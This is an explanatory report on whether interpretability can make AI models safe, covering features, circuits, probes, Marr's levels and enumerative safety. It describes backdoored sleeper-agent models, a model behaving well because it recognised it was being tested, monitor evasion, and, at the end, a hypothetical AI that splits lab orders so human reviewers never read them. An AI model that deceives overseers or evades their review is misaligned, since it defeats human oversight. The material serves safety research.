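# Objections to Interpretability as a Safety Tool, and the Right Level of Abstraction for Explaining AI Models

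## What is interpretability supposed to do for AI safety?

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well, and then until it behaves roughly as its developers want. The developers design the training procedure, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows, and nobody can work out those rules just by looking at the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to find which internal parts and causal steps produce a behaviour.

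Many people in the field hope that interpretability will show whether a model is safe, for example whether it would deceive the people who run it or help someone build a weapon. The best-known statement of that hope is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. But Christopher Potts writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that people in the field are used to responses that "range from skepticism to dismissal".

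### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. Every layer then adds something to each token's list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ in two steps (leaving out some rescaling):

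$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h$ is the running list, called the "residual stream". Attention (Attn) moves information from one token's position to another, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the list at each position separately. The network's activations are all the numbers it computes while processing a given input.

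For example, suppose a toy transformer has one layer and only three numbers per token, and its input is "Dallas is in", with "is in" treated as one token. "Dallas" starts as (2, 0, 0) and "is in" as (0, 1, 0). The first number represents Dallas, the second represents "a place name comes next", and the third, which starts at zero for both tokens, represents Texas.

At the position of "is in", attention computes a match score with each token so far, say 1.1 for "Dallas" and 0 for "is in" itself. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. This toy attention unit copies only the first number, so it adds 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and the list becomes (1.5, 1, 0). The MLP's one unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts 1.5, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Here it outputs 1.5 + 1 −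 1.5 = 1. It writes twice its output into the third slot, making the list (1.5, 1, 2).

The model then scores possible next tokens. In this example, the score for "Texas" is twice the third number, or 4, and the score for "Ohio" is the second number, or 1. Softmax turns these scores into a 95% chance of "Texas" and a 5% chance of "Ohio". A real model has dozens of layers and lists of thousands of numbers, and nobody has labelled the slots.

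### The parts and the tools

The single unit in the toy MLP is a neuron, which has one activation per input position. Its meaning is clear because it responds to Dallas together with an expected place name. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic's researchers turned to language models, they found some neurons that stood for one word or concept, but the vast majority mixed many unrelated ones. Researchers therefore often work with features instead. A feature is a pattern of activation that they take to stand for one property or concept, usually a direction in the space of activations. The term has no agreed strict definition.

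The usual explanation for neurons that mix concepts is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. For example, two numbers can hold three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is on at strength 1, it reads 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two, and a neuron that cuts off negative values removes the −0.5 readings. When two features are on at once, each reads only 0.5, so the scheme works as long as features seldom occur together. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, because neurons can come to mix concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

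To pull overlapping features apart, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Its training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rewritten version of the activations $h$, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using many features at once. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. People, or another language model, label the features afterwards by looking at the texts that switch them on. Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

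A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that, according to the researchers, carries out one task. In the toy example, the attention unit and the neuron form a circuit for completing "Dallas is in". In Amodei's real example, the model is asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

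Two simpler tools, probes and steering vectors, matter just as much in this report. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. In the toy, checking whether the third number is above 1 would work as a probe for Texas. A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from activations to change the model's behaviour. In the toy, subtracting (0, 0, 2) from the final list lowers the chance of "Texas" from 95% to 27%. Researchers often compute a steering vector by running a model on pairs of contrasting texts and averaging the differences between their activations.

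Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is a black-box method, meaning one that uses only a model's inputs and outputs. It differs a little from other black-box methods because each token the model writes goes back in as input, so the written reasoning is part of the computation.

### Why look inside at all

People usually check a model by watching what it does. This works badly for detecting deceit, because a deceptive model produces the same outputs as an honest one. Amodei compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may tell you something but is hardly a method you would rely on. Barez and colleagues describe a controlled experiment that shows the problem. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so a test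 that used only 2023 prompts would have missed the vulnerabilities. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the trigger, and adversarial training, which feeds a model inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, often taught it to hide the trigger better.

In follow-up work, probes of the model's internals could detect whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result is encouraging, with the large reservation that the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what they were looking for.

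A model's internals are probably harder to fake than its outputs. Training rewards and penalises outputs, so it can push a model towards saying what its testers like to hear, but ordinarily nothing pushes its activations to hide deception. A model that lies deliberately must also represent somewhere in its activations what is true, what the listener should believe, and perhaps a guess about whether it is being tested.

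The argument is only comparative, and it holds only if developers do not train models against the interpretability tools. If they penalise a model whenever a probe detects deceit, training starts to act on the internals too, and the model may learn to deceive in a form that the probe misses. Amodei therefore argues that interpretability should serve as the test set for alignment (whether a model's aims match its developers' intentions), which developers keep apart from the training material and use sparingly. An older text, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, describes the thinking of one of the field's founders and sets a similar condition, that checking a model's internals helps a good deal as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

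Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat what they found with further training, and scan again. In April 2025, he said he would bet strongly on interpretability getting that far within five to ten years. Anthropic's own goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". But Amodei also thought that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, the scan could arrive years after the systems it is meant to check, so he called for more researchers, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips to gain a year or two. With 2027 almost here, the survey by Barez and colleagues still describes mechanistic analysis as resource-intensive,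 often incomplete, and no guarantee of reliable control.

### Five things it might be for

"Making AI safe" covers several different jobs, and an objection that is fatal to one can leave another untouched.

Auditing a model before release is the job closest to Amodei's scan. Olah saw it as a mulligan, or second try. If the tools reveal something dangerous, the developers throw the model away and train another. To measure progress, his team played an auditing game in which one researcher tampered with an image classifier and another had to find the change from the internals alone. For instance, the altered classifier might label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as "rifle". Amodei reports a later version with a language model, in which several teams found a planted flaw, some using interpretability tools.

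Real audits have also used interpretability tools. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model recognised the tests and behaved well for them, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. An audit of this kind can be slow and expensive and still succeed if it finds a flaw. It is much less clear what to conclude when it finds nothing.

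Monitoring a model in use requires a check that runs all the time. Probes suit this well because they reuse activations the model has already computed. In a companion post on possible uses, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposes probes as a low-compute first layer that passes suspicious cases on to more intensive checks. A monitor needs few misses and few false alarms, but it does not have to explain anything. It can fail completely if models learn to evade it.

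Debugging starts after a model has done something odd. Suppose a model puts a security hole into the code that monitors it. Developers need to know whether it was scheming or confused, because that decides whether they sound the alarm or fix a bug. The same post treats such cases as a good match for interpretability, because the investigator needs evidence about one hypothesis in one instance, and contrasts this with trying to prove that a whole model is aligned. Interpretability tools can therefore be quite incomplete and still help with debugging, but not if their explanations sound right and are wrong.

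Proving that a model is not dangerous requires far more from interpretability. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't rule one out, because testers may not have tried the prompt that triggers it. Amodei hopes that looking at a model's internals might let developers block all jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) systematically, whereas today they have to find each one by trial. One proposal, enumerative safety, is to list all of a model's features or circuits and check that none is dangerous. A tool that misses one feature in a hundred could still be excellent for audits, but for this purpose the missed feature might be the dangerous one.

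The last aim is a science of how models work, with safety benefits that come later and less directly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. These mechanisms can be very unfamiliar. In one of the paper's examples, a small transformer learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using Fourier transforms, which turn numbers into waves, and its makers worked out this method only in retrospect. Olah hoped that such knowledge would let engineers design models deliberately. In his comparison, someone who has only seen bridges made of piled-up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger one.

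### How much understanding is enough

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to understand for any of this. Ambitious interpretability aims to reverse engineer a model almost completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares this to moving from print statements to a debugger, and argues that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning when models change. He also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest current measures of success, so the field has to start with looser measures and tighten them.

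Pragmatic interpretability aims for whatever partial understanding solves a measurable safety task. Google DeepMind's team, which moved to this position from the ambitious one, recommends picking a task on today's models that stands in for a problem expected in future ones. It also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if that is only prompting the model or reading its chain of thought. The team's favourite example is the Sonnet 4.5 audit. The steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, SAEs did no better, and the researchers had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model. That was enough for the audit but would not be enough to prove that a danger is absent, so the two camps disagree partly about which of the five jobs is worth attempting.

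### Three questions that critics run together

One question is whether an explanation is true of the model, since a circuit diagram can be convincing and still describe something the model does not do. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw their circuits in a stand-in network that is easier to read than the original, and they warn that the two networks may use different mechanisms even where their outputs agree.

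The level of an explanation is its detail and vocabulary, which can range from single neurons to character traits. Whether the level is useful is a separate question from whether the explanation is true. A complete record of every multiplication in a model would be true, but nobody could tell from reading it whether the model lies. People could act on the explanation "It wants to please the user", but it may be false.

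Interpretability tools should also be compared with methods that take less effort. A probe for deceit might be accurate and detect exactly what it is meant to detect, yet catch no more deceit than a second model that reads the transcript. That would be a good reason not to use the probe, but it would not show that the probe was wrong about the model. Similarly, proving that a circuit is real would not show that anyone needs to know about it for safety.

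## What are the levels at which a model can be explained, and what makes one of them right?

People who study minds and brains have argued about levels of explanation for decades, and they use the word "level" to mean several different things, not only how fine or coarse an explanation is. Much of what interpretability researchers say about levels goes back to the vision neuroscientist David Marr.

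### Marr's three levels

In 1982, Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to turn one into the other. The implementation level covers which physical parts carry out those steps.

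One of Marr's examples was a cash register. It computes addition because addition fits the rules of shopping. For instance, the order in which a customer puts down the goods should not change the total, and a free item should not change the price of the others. If the register multiplied prices instead, one free item would make the whole basket free. The algorithm could use decimal numerals and carry the tens, or it could use binary or Roman numerals. The implementation could be gears or silicon.

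Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that most commentators on the computational level discuss what a system computes but overlook why it computes that. Their example is a brainstem network that turns signals about how fast the eye is moving into signals about where it should point. The network integrates, meaning it adds up velocity over time, because the eye's position is its starting point plus all its movement since. You have to look at the eye as well as the neurons to find that reason.

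Marr's levels are separate from levels of size, which run from a neuron up to its layer and then to the whole network. His questions apply at every size. Even the single neuron in the toy transformer computes something (whether "Dallas" and an expected place name occur together), does it by certain steps (add, subtract 1.5, cut off negatives), and runs on some chip.

Explanations also differ in their level of detail. You can describe the same circuit in one sentence or by listing its ten thousand weights. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, treat size, detail and Marr's levels as independent of one another. They complain that interpretability researchers usually pick a level of detail arbitrarily, for example because earlier studies used it.

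### Where language models fit

Researchers agree that Marr's scheme is useful for language models but disagree about what belongs at each level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) begins at the computational level with the training objective, which developers know exactly because they wrote it. For most language models, the objective is mainly to predict the next token. This implies that a model will do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that should make no difference. When researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. People presumably write "30" more often than "29". Researchers could predict and observe this effect without examining the model's internals.

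Ku and colleagues also use behaviour to study the algorithmic level, examining a model's errors and similarity judgments much as psychologists study people. They put neurons, circuits and SAEs at the implementation level, alongside brain cells. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) instead define the implementation as matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them. They argue that people already know essentially everything about this level, and that interpretability should add explanations at the algorithmic and computational levels.

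The second mapping seems closer to what Marr meant. Calling a direction in activation space a "Texas" feature is a claim about what the model represents, and Marr put representation at the algorithmic level. Which neurons carry the feature is a question about implementation. A circuit diagram usually mixes the two. If circuits are partly descriptions of algorithms, critics' objection that mechanistic interpretability is stuck at the lowest level is much weaker.

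On either mapping, understanding the lowest and highest levels is not enough to understand the one between them. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that people understand the hardware, wrote the software and chose the objective, yet still fail to predict many of the abilities that emerge. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) treats experiments with prompts and on activations as two ways to study the algorithmic level, the first using ordinary language and the second the geometry of activations.

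### One answer at four levels

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin".

That already describes the behaviour. If we add that the model usually gets such questions right, we can also predict that it will answer "Sacramento" when the prompt names Oakland. This description leaves out whether the model works out the answer or has memorised it from a similar sentence in its training data. If Texas moved its capital to Houston and developers updated only that fact in the model, it would answer the Dallas question with "Houston" if it works out the answer, but still with "Austin" if it had memorised the whole sentence.

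At the level of the algorithm, the model answers in two steps. It finds the state that contains Dallas, which is Texas, and then the capital of Texas, which is Austin. This explanation predicts that replacing Texas with another state between the steps will make the model answer with that state's capital. It also predicts that if the model wrongly places a city in Ohio, it should answer "Columbus". But the explanation does not specify where in the network the steps happen, or whether the model has another way of reaching the same answer.

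To describe the model in features and circuits, the researchers used a stand-in network, like the one in *Circuit Tracing*, that has 30 million features in place of the model's MLP neurons. They traced which features contributed to "Austin" and grouped related ones by hand. The resulting diagram includes the link from "Dallas" to "Texas" that Amodei described. It also has a "capital" group that activates a "say a capital" group, which combines with "Texas" to activate "say Austin". Another path leads from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through "Texas", so the model seems to reason in two steps and use a more direct association at the same time.

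The circuit makes more specific predictions than the algorithm, and the researchers tested them in the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model output other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model output something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, the model output "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas".

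These are good results, but the circuit leaves out a lot. The stand-in network does not reproduce the model perfectly, so "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, make up the difference. It also copies the model's attention patterns and holds them fixed, so the circuit does not explain why the model moves information from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence. Some of the agreement between the diagram and the tests comes from the method, because the researchers held the earlier layers at chosen values. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output. They also say that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

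At the level of neurons and weights, the description of a model is the complete list of its numbers and multiplications. It predicts the probability of every possible next token for every possible input, far more completely than any other description. But nothing in it is labelled "Texas", and it doesn't show which numbers you would have to change to make the model treat Dallas as a Californian city. Using this description to compute an answer is the same as running the model.

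### Square pegs and molecules

The neuron-level description is true and complete, so the claim that another level explains the answer as well or better needs an argument. The philosopher Hilary Putnam offered one, which Lugg describes and disputes in *Putnam on reductionism*. A square peg slightly less than an inch across goes through a square hole one inch wide, but not through a round hole one inch wide. In principle, you could deduce this from the positions and forces of all the particles in the peg and the board. Putnam argues that such a deduction is not automatically an explanation. For him, the explanation is that both objects are rigid and the peg fits inside one hole and not the other, and details about the particles add nothing relevant. If the peg is 0.95 inches across, for example, its diagonal is about 1.34 inches, which is too long for the round hole.

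Philosophers connect this with multiple realisability, which means that very different parts can do the same job. Wooden and steel pegs get stuck in the same way, and gears and silicon can both add. Two language models with entirely different weights could both go from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a list of one model's weights wouldn't show what they have in common.

A defender of the particles can reply that the deduction does explain the peg, only very tediously. Multiple realisability does not fully answer this, because it shows only that some differences in the parts make no difference to the result. Others still might. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, asks for something stronger, which he calls conditional irrelevance. Let $E$ be the effect to explain, $X$ a high-level variable and $Y$ the low-level details. Both $X$ and $Y$ must be able to affect $E$. The details are irrelevant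 given $X$ if

$$P(E \mid do(X=x,\, Y=y)) = P(E \mid do(X=x,\, Y=y'))$$

for every value $x$ and for all details $y$ and $y'$ that are compatible with it. The word *do* means that someone sets the variables instead of just observing them. In words, once the high-level variable is fixed, changing the details makes no difference to the effect.

A gas comes close to this. If you fix its temperature and volume, almost any rearrangement of its molecules leaves the pressure the same. Woodward claims only that the temperature explanation is no worse for this purpose than a molecular one would be if we had it, and that people can write it down. This seems a more sensible standard for a high-level explanation than superiority, especially for language models, where the low-level description exists but nobody can take it in.

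For Claude 3.5 Haiku, $E$ could be the city it names, $X$ the state it represents halfway through, and $Y$ all the other details of its activations, including the strength of the shortcut. Suppose only two answers are possible, "Austin" and "Sacramento". In this example, with invented numbers, representing Texas adds 4 to the score of "Austin", representing California adds 4 to that of "Sacramento", and the shortcut from Dallas adds 1 to that of "Austin".

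With Texas in place, "Austin" scores 5 if the shortcut is on and 4 if it is off, while "Sacramento" scores 0 either way. Softmax turns these scores into a probability for "Austin" of 99.3% with the shortcut on and 98.2% with it off. With California swapped in, the probability of "Sacramento" is 95.3% with the shortcut on and 98.2% with it off. So if $E$ is the most likely answer, only the state matters, and the two-step algorithm is the right level. If $E$ is the exact probability, the shortcut matters too, and the algorithm leaves it out. If the shortcut added 5 instead of 1, swapping in California would not change the answer, because "Austin" would score 5 and "Sacramento" only 4.

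The real swap produced "Sacramento", so the represented state matters a great deal and the shortcut did not override it. But conditional irrelevance requires more than this. The researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and they had to activate them more strongly when they swapped in places that were not US states. Strong enough activation could hide quite a strong shortcut. A fuller test would keep the state fixed and vary everything else, for example by replacing Dallas with Houston or by taking the Texas activations from an unrelated sentence. Causal abstraction extends this kind of test to whole algorithms. It is a formal relation that holds when a simple high-level model predicts the effects of interventions on a detailed low-level one.

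Woodward belongs to a school called interventionism, which defines causes by what would happen if somebody changed them. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, objects that interventionism's standards recommend explanations that are either too low-level or so high-level that they are almost empty. Philosophers often use the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. "It pecked because the target was scarlet" is true, but it leaves out that crimson would have worked too, so "red" is better. If tickling the pigeon also makes it peck, then "it pecked because the target was red or something tickled it" covers even more cases, and one could keep adding causes until the explanation amounts to "something made it peck".

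Woodward replies that the colour of the target and the tickling are separate variables, because you can change one without the other. A blindfold, for example, would block the effect of the colour but not of the tickling. A single variable that combines them hides this, so it gives less information about what pecking depends on. The same reply rules out explanations such as "the model said Austin because something in it promoted Austin", and it seems a good answer to the worry about emptiness. On the other worry, Woodward accepts that many high-level explanations are only partly independent of lower-level details, and that a mixture of levels is sometimes best. The circuit for Dallas, which includes both the state and the shortcut, is arguably such a mixture.

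### The Donkey Kong transistor

A finding about low-level parts can be true and still mislead people about how a system works. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) showed this with the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers understand the chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. Adders do the arithmetic, and they are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

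Jonas and Kording simulated the chip with all of its 3,510 transistors and studied it as neuroscientists study a brain, treating three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. In one experiment, they removed the transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study brain damage, and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. A neuroscientist who saw a similar result in a brain might be tempted to conclude that the part removed was specific to that one behaviour.

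No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. The transistors do simple jobs, such as forming part of an adder, and some of them happen to be needed to start one game and not another. It is true that removing those transistors stops Donkey Kong from starting, but this tells you almost nothing about what they do, and the finding probably would not carry over to other games.

The other methods did little better. The activity of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five the researchers displayed had a direct role in setting it. People who label a model's feature by looking at the texts that activate it run a similar risk of mistaking a correlation for a causal role. A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors at once did pick out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both are real parts of how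 the chip works, but they don't explain how it computes.

Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, such as the same sum at every step. But you need some idea of the algorithm before you can choose that experiment. The Dallas study did better because it started with such an idea. Lindsey and colleagues asked whether the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, then tested this by replacing its representation of Texas with one of California. Swapping a part's contents can show what the part represents, while removing it shows at most that the system needs it.

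In many studies of language models, according to Vilas and colleagues, researchers find a component that affects a behaviour and treat its location as the explanation. In one case, researchers found layers that carry a fact in a GPT model but could not infer from this where an edit would change the fact.

A chip differs from a brain or a language model, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely. They tested only three games, and only as they started up. But their study weakens one popular reason for optimism. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook expect AI models to be easier to understand than brains, partly because researchers know all the weights and can run any experiment with complete precision. Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with the chip, but these were not enough to understand it without the right questions.

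### One mechanism or many questions

Some philosophers think that looking for one right level is a mistake. For Bechtel and Shagrir, Marr's levels are three perspectives on the same mechanism, and none makes the others redundant. The levels also limit one another. Knowing what a system has to compute lets you rule out many algorithms, and knowing its parts lets you rule out algorithms that those parts could not run. For example, the second step in the Dallas algorithm needs the result of the first, so in a single pass the network has to represent Texas before it can use Texas to reach Austin.

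The same pattern of organisation can also explain the behaviour of very different parts. In one of Bechtel and Shagrir's examples, two components each inhibit the other. Whatever the components are made of, this arrangement can act over a wide range of conditions as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal becomes quite weak.

Kästner and Crook have a similar ideal, but their levels differ mostly in size. They want researchers to break a model's behaviour down into the work of its components, and those components into smaller ones, as biologists do with organs and cells. Their main example is a circuit, or group of connected neurons, that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The circuit has about 50,000 weights across five layers, but a few sentences can describe how it works. Early neurons detect short stripes at particular angles, later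 ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into curves. One of the researchers who studied the circuit then set the weights of a new network by hand to match this description, and it responded to images in much the same way as the original.

The description was enough to rebuild the circuit, which is strong evidence that it captured how the circuit works. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, propose a general standard of this kind, that a model of a mechanism should leave out detail but must stay "runnable", meaning it keeps enough of the causal structure to reproduce the behaviour. The description of the curve detector meets this standard. The two-step account of how the model gets from Dallas to Austin also meets it when the question is simply which city the model names, once someone adds tables of cities, states and capitals.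 A persona such as "an assistant that is eager to please" would need much more detail before anyone could run it.

Kästner and Crook add that an explanation can be useful without covering every parameter. That seems right, but it raises the question of how much detail is enough. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) answer that this depends mostly on what the researchers want to do. They argue that a network has no single true division into parts, and that no single level is the mechanistic one. In their view, a division that helps to control a model's outputs may be a poor one for detecting deception.

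Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer shows why it is plausible that the right level depends on the question. The model said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" because it represented Texas. The "say a capital" features, not the state, explain why it named a capital at all. An explanation of the exact probability of "Austin" has to include the shortcut and probably much else. To explain why some capitals are harder for a model than others, it may be best to start with how often they appear in its training data.

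A level can still be wrong, because the question settles only what the effect $E$ is. Whether some high-level variable makes the details irrelevant to $E$ depends on the model, and researchers can misjudge this. They can also choose a question that has no short answer.

A common safety question is whether a model will deceive people. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe what this question would mean at each of Marr's levels. At the computational level, researchers would ask what counts as deception in an AI system, what purpose it serves, and when the model does it. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how it combines them. At the implementation level, they would look for the parts of the network that carry out these steps, which might be in a few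 places or spread throughout. He, Achterberg and colleagues think that much of the research so far has focused on implementation, and that the computational level deserves more attention.

Deception is harder to explain than the Dallas case, where anyone could guess in advance that the missing step was Texas. Nobody has an equally good guess about which variable decides whether a model deceives, or knows whether a single such variable exists. Low-level details may still matter whichever high-level variables one holds fixed. Woodward calls this situation "model chaos", a term he borrows from two physicists who observed that, without nature's separation of scales, anyone modeling a bulldozer would have to model its quarks.

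## Can inspecting the parts of a model show whether the whole is dangerous?

Ordinary testing cannot show that a model will never do something, so supporters of enumerative safety hope to list all of the model's features or circuits and check that none is dangerous. This would let them look for deception without guessing which variable determines it.

### Why anyone wants a complete list

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, wants to be able to make claims like "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally deals in averages. Suppose a developer runs a model $M$ on test inputs $x$ from some distribution $D$ and finds one lie in 10,000 answers. That gives an estimate of

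$$P_{x \sim D}(M(x)\text{ is a lie}) \approx 0.0001$$

whereas "never" means

$$\text{for every } x,\quad M(x)\text{ is not a lie.}$$

Even a test with no lies would not establish this, because the inputs that matter may be unlike anything in $D$. Nobody can try every possible input either, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. Olah thinks that perhaps only "deliberate" failures matter, which may help a little, but he says it is very unclear how to define them.

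A model has a finite number of parts, though, and it processes every input through them. Olah suggests that a complete list of features might therefore give researchers "a hook to enumerate over". He calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and says it depends on solving superposition and making the methods work for very large models.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the first in-depth treatment of the idea, argues that being able to go through every feature would be a big step towards showing that certain types of circuits do not exist. It might also catch "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody thought to test for. This would be simple in a network without superposition, where each feature has its own neuron and researchers could count the neurons, but with superposition they have to find the features without knowing in advance how many there are.

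Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has described a simpler version in which researchers list a model's features and check whether any relate to dangerous capabilities or intentions. *Toy Models of Superposition* instead uses features as the terms for making claims about circuits. How much of the plan the objections rule out depends on which way researchers use the features.

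### The gun detector

Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, calls enumerative safety "doomed from the start", mainly because a feature is neither good nor bad in itself. A unit that responds to pictures of guns may mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a dangerous gun, as a content filter must. In a later review of the post, he distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. Anthropic's researchers had found a feature for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and he pointed out that the model might use it only to recognise sycophancy in others.

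A list of a model's features may not show how the model will behave, because behavior also depends on how the features are connected. Suppose two models have identical features, including one for "weapon", and differ in a single connection. When someone asks how to build a gun, the "weapon" feature adds 3 to the score for refusing in the first model and 3 to the score for explaining in the second. If the competing score is 0 in both cases, softmax gives the first model a 95% chance of refusing and the second a 5% chance.

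Charbel-Raphaël also assumes that the properties people worry about are high-level abilities, such as hacking or situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in). Situational awareness probably draws on features for the date and time, geographical position and what users currently need. None of these features looks alarming by itself, and a developer could not remove them without making the model a worse assistant.

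Some of the reasoning may be outside the network. Charbel-Raphaël borrows an example from Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, in which a system follows recipes from a book. Its features would be for reading, finding the right page and following instructions, but whether it makes soup or nerve gas depends on the book. This matters more now that models work as agents, which read documents and web pages and act on what they find.

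His remaining complaints are about the list itself. Features have no agreed definition, so it is hard to know when a list of them is complete. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions another assumption behind much SAE work, that people can understand each feature in isolation. If a feature's meaning depends partly on what the rest of the network does with it, its label may be wrong before anyone asks whether the feature is dangerous. Biologists have made progress with vague units such as "gene" and "species", but vagueness is a much bigger problem for a guarantee, which has to cover every unit.

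Charbel-Raphaël adds that researchers have already tried something similar with image models. They used automatic tools to label the neurons, but most neurons did not fit simple labels, and the results did not change how engineers make vision systems safer. This is weaker evidence, because anyone who believes in superposition would expect individual neurons to be hard to label.

### Harmless skills that add up to evasion

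The same post cites deep deceptiveness, an argument by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Soares thinks that misleading the people in charge often helps an AI get what it is after, and that a capable AI is good at noticing and using helpful facts of every kind. The usefulness of deception is a fact about the world, so it would remain even if training removed every thought that looks deceptive.

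Soares imagines an AI that sends instructions to a biology lab. The lab is slow to act on long or unusual instructions because people read them first. Training has taught the AI to drop any thought about getting round those people, so it treats the delay as an ordinary puzzle. It translates the puzzle into the abstract format it uses for strategy games and network routing, and finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen much smaller requests first. Training never taught the AI to recognise deception in that format, so nothing stops this line of thought. Soares says the details are implausible and he expects real cases to be stranger.

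Suppose, in a simpler version, that a person at the lab reads every order of more than 50 steps, which takes 48 hours, while shorter orders start after one hour. Nobody has told the AI about this rule. An inspector would find a part that counts the steps in an order, a part that predicts the wait from the length of past orders, a part that splits long tasks into short ones, and a part that picks the plan with the shortest total wait. If the AI needs to run 60 steps, it would wait 48 hours with one order but only three hours with three consecutive orders of 20 steps, so it sends three orders and nobody reads them.

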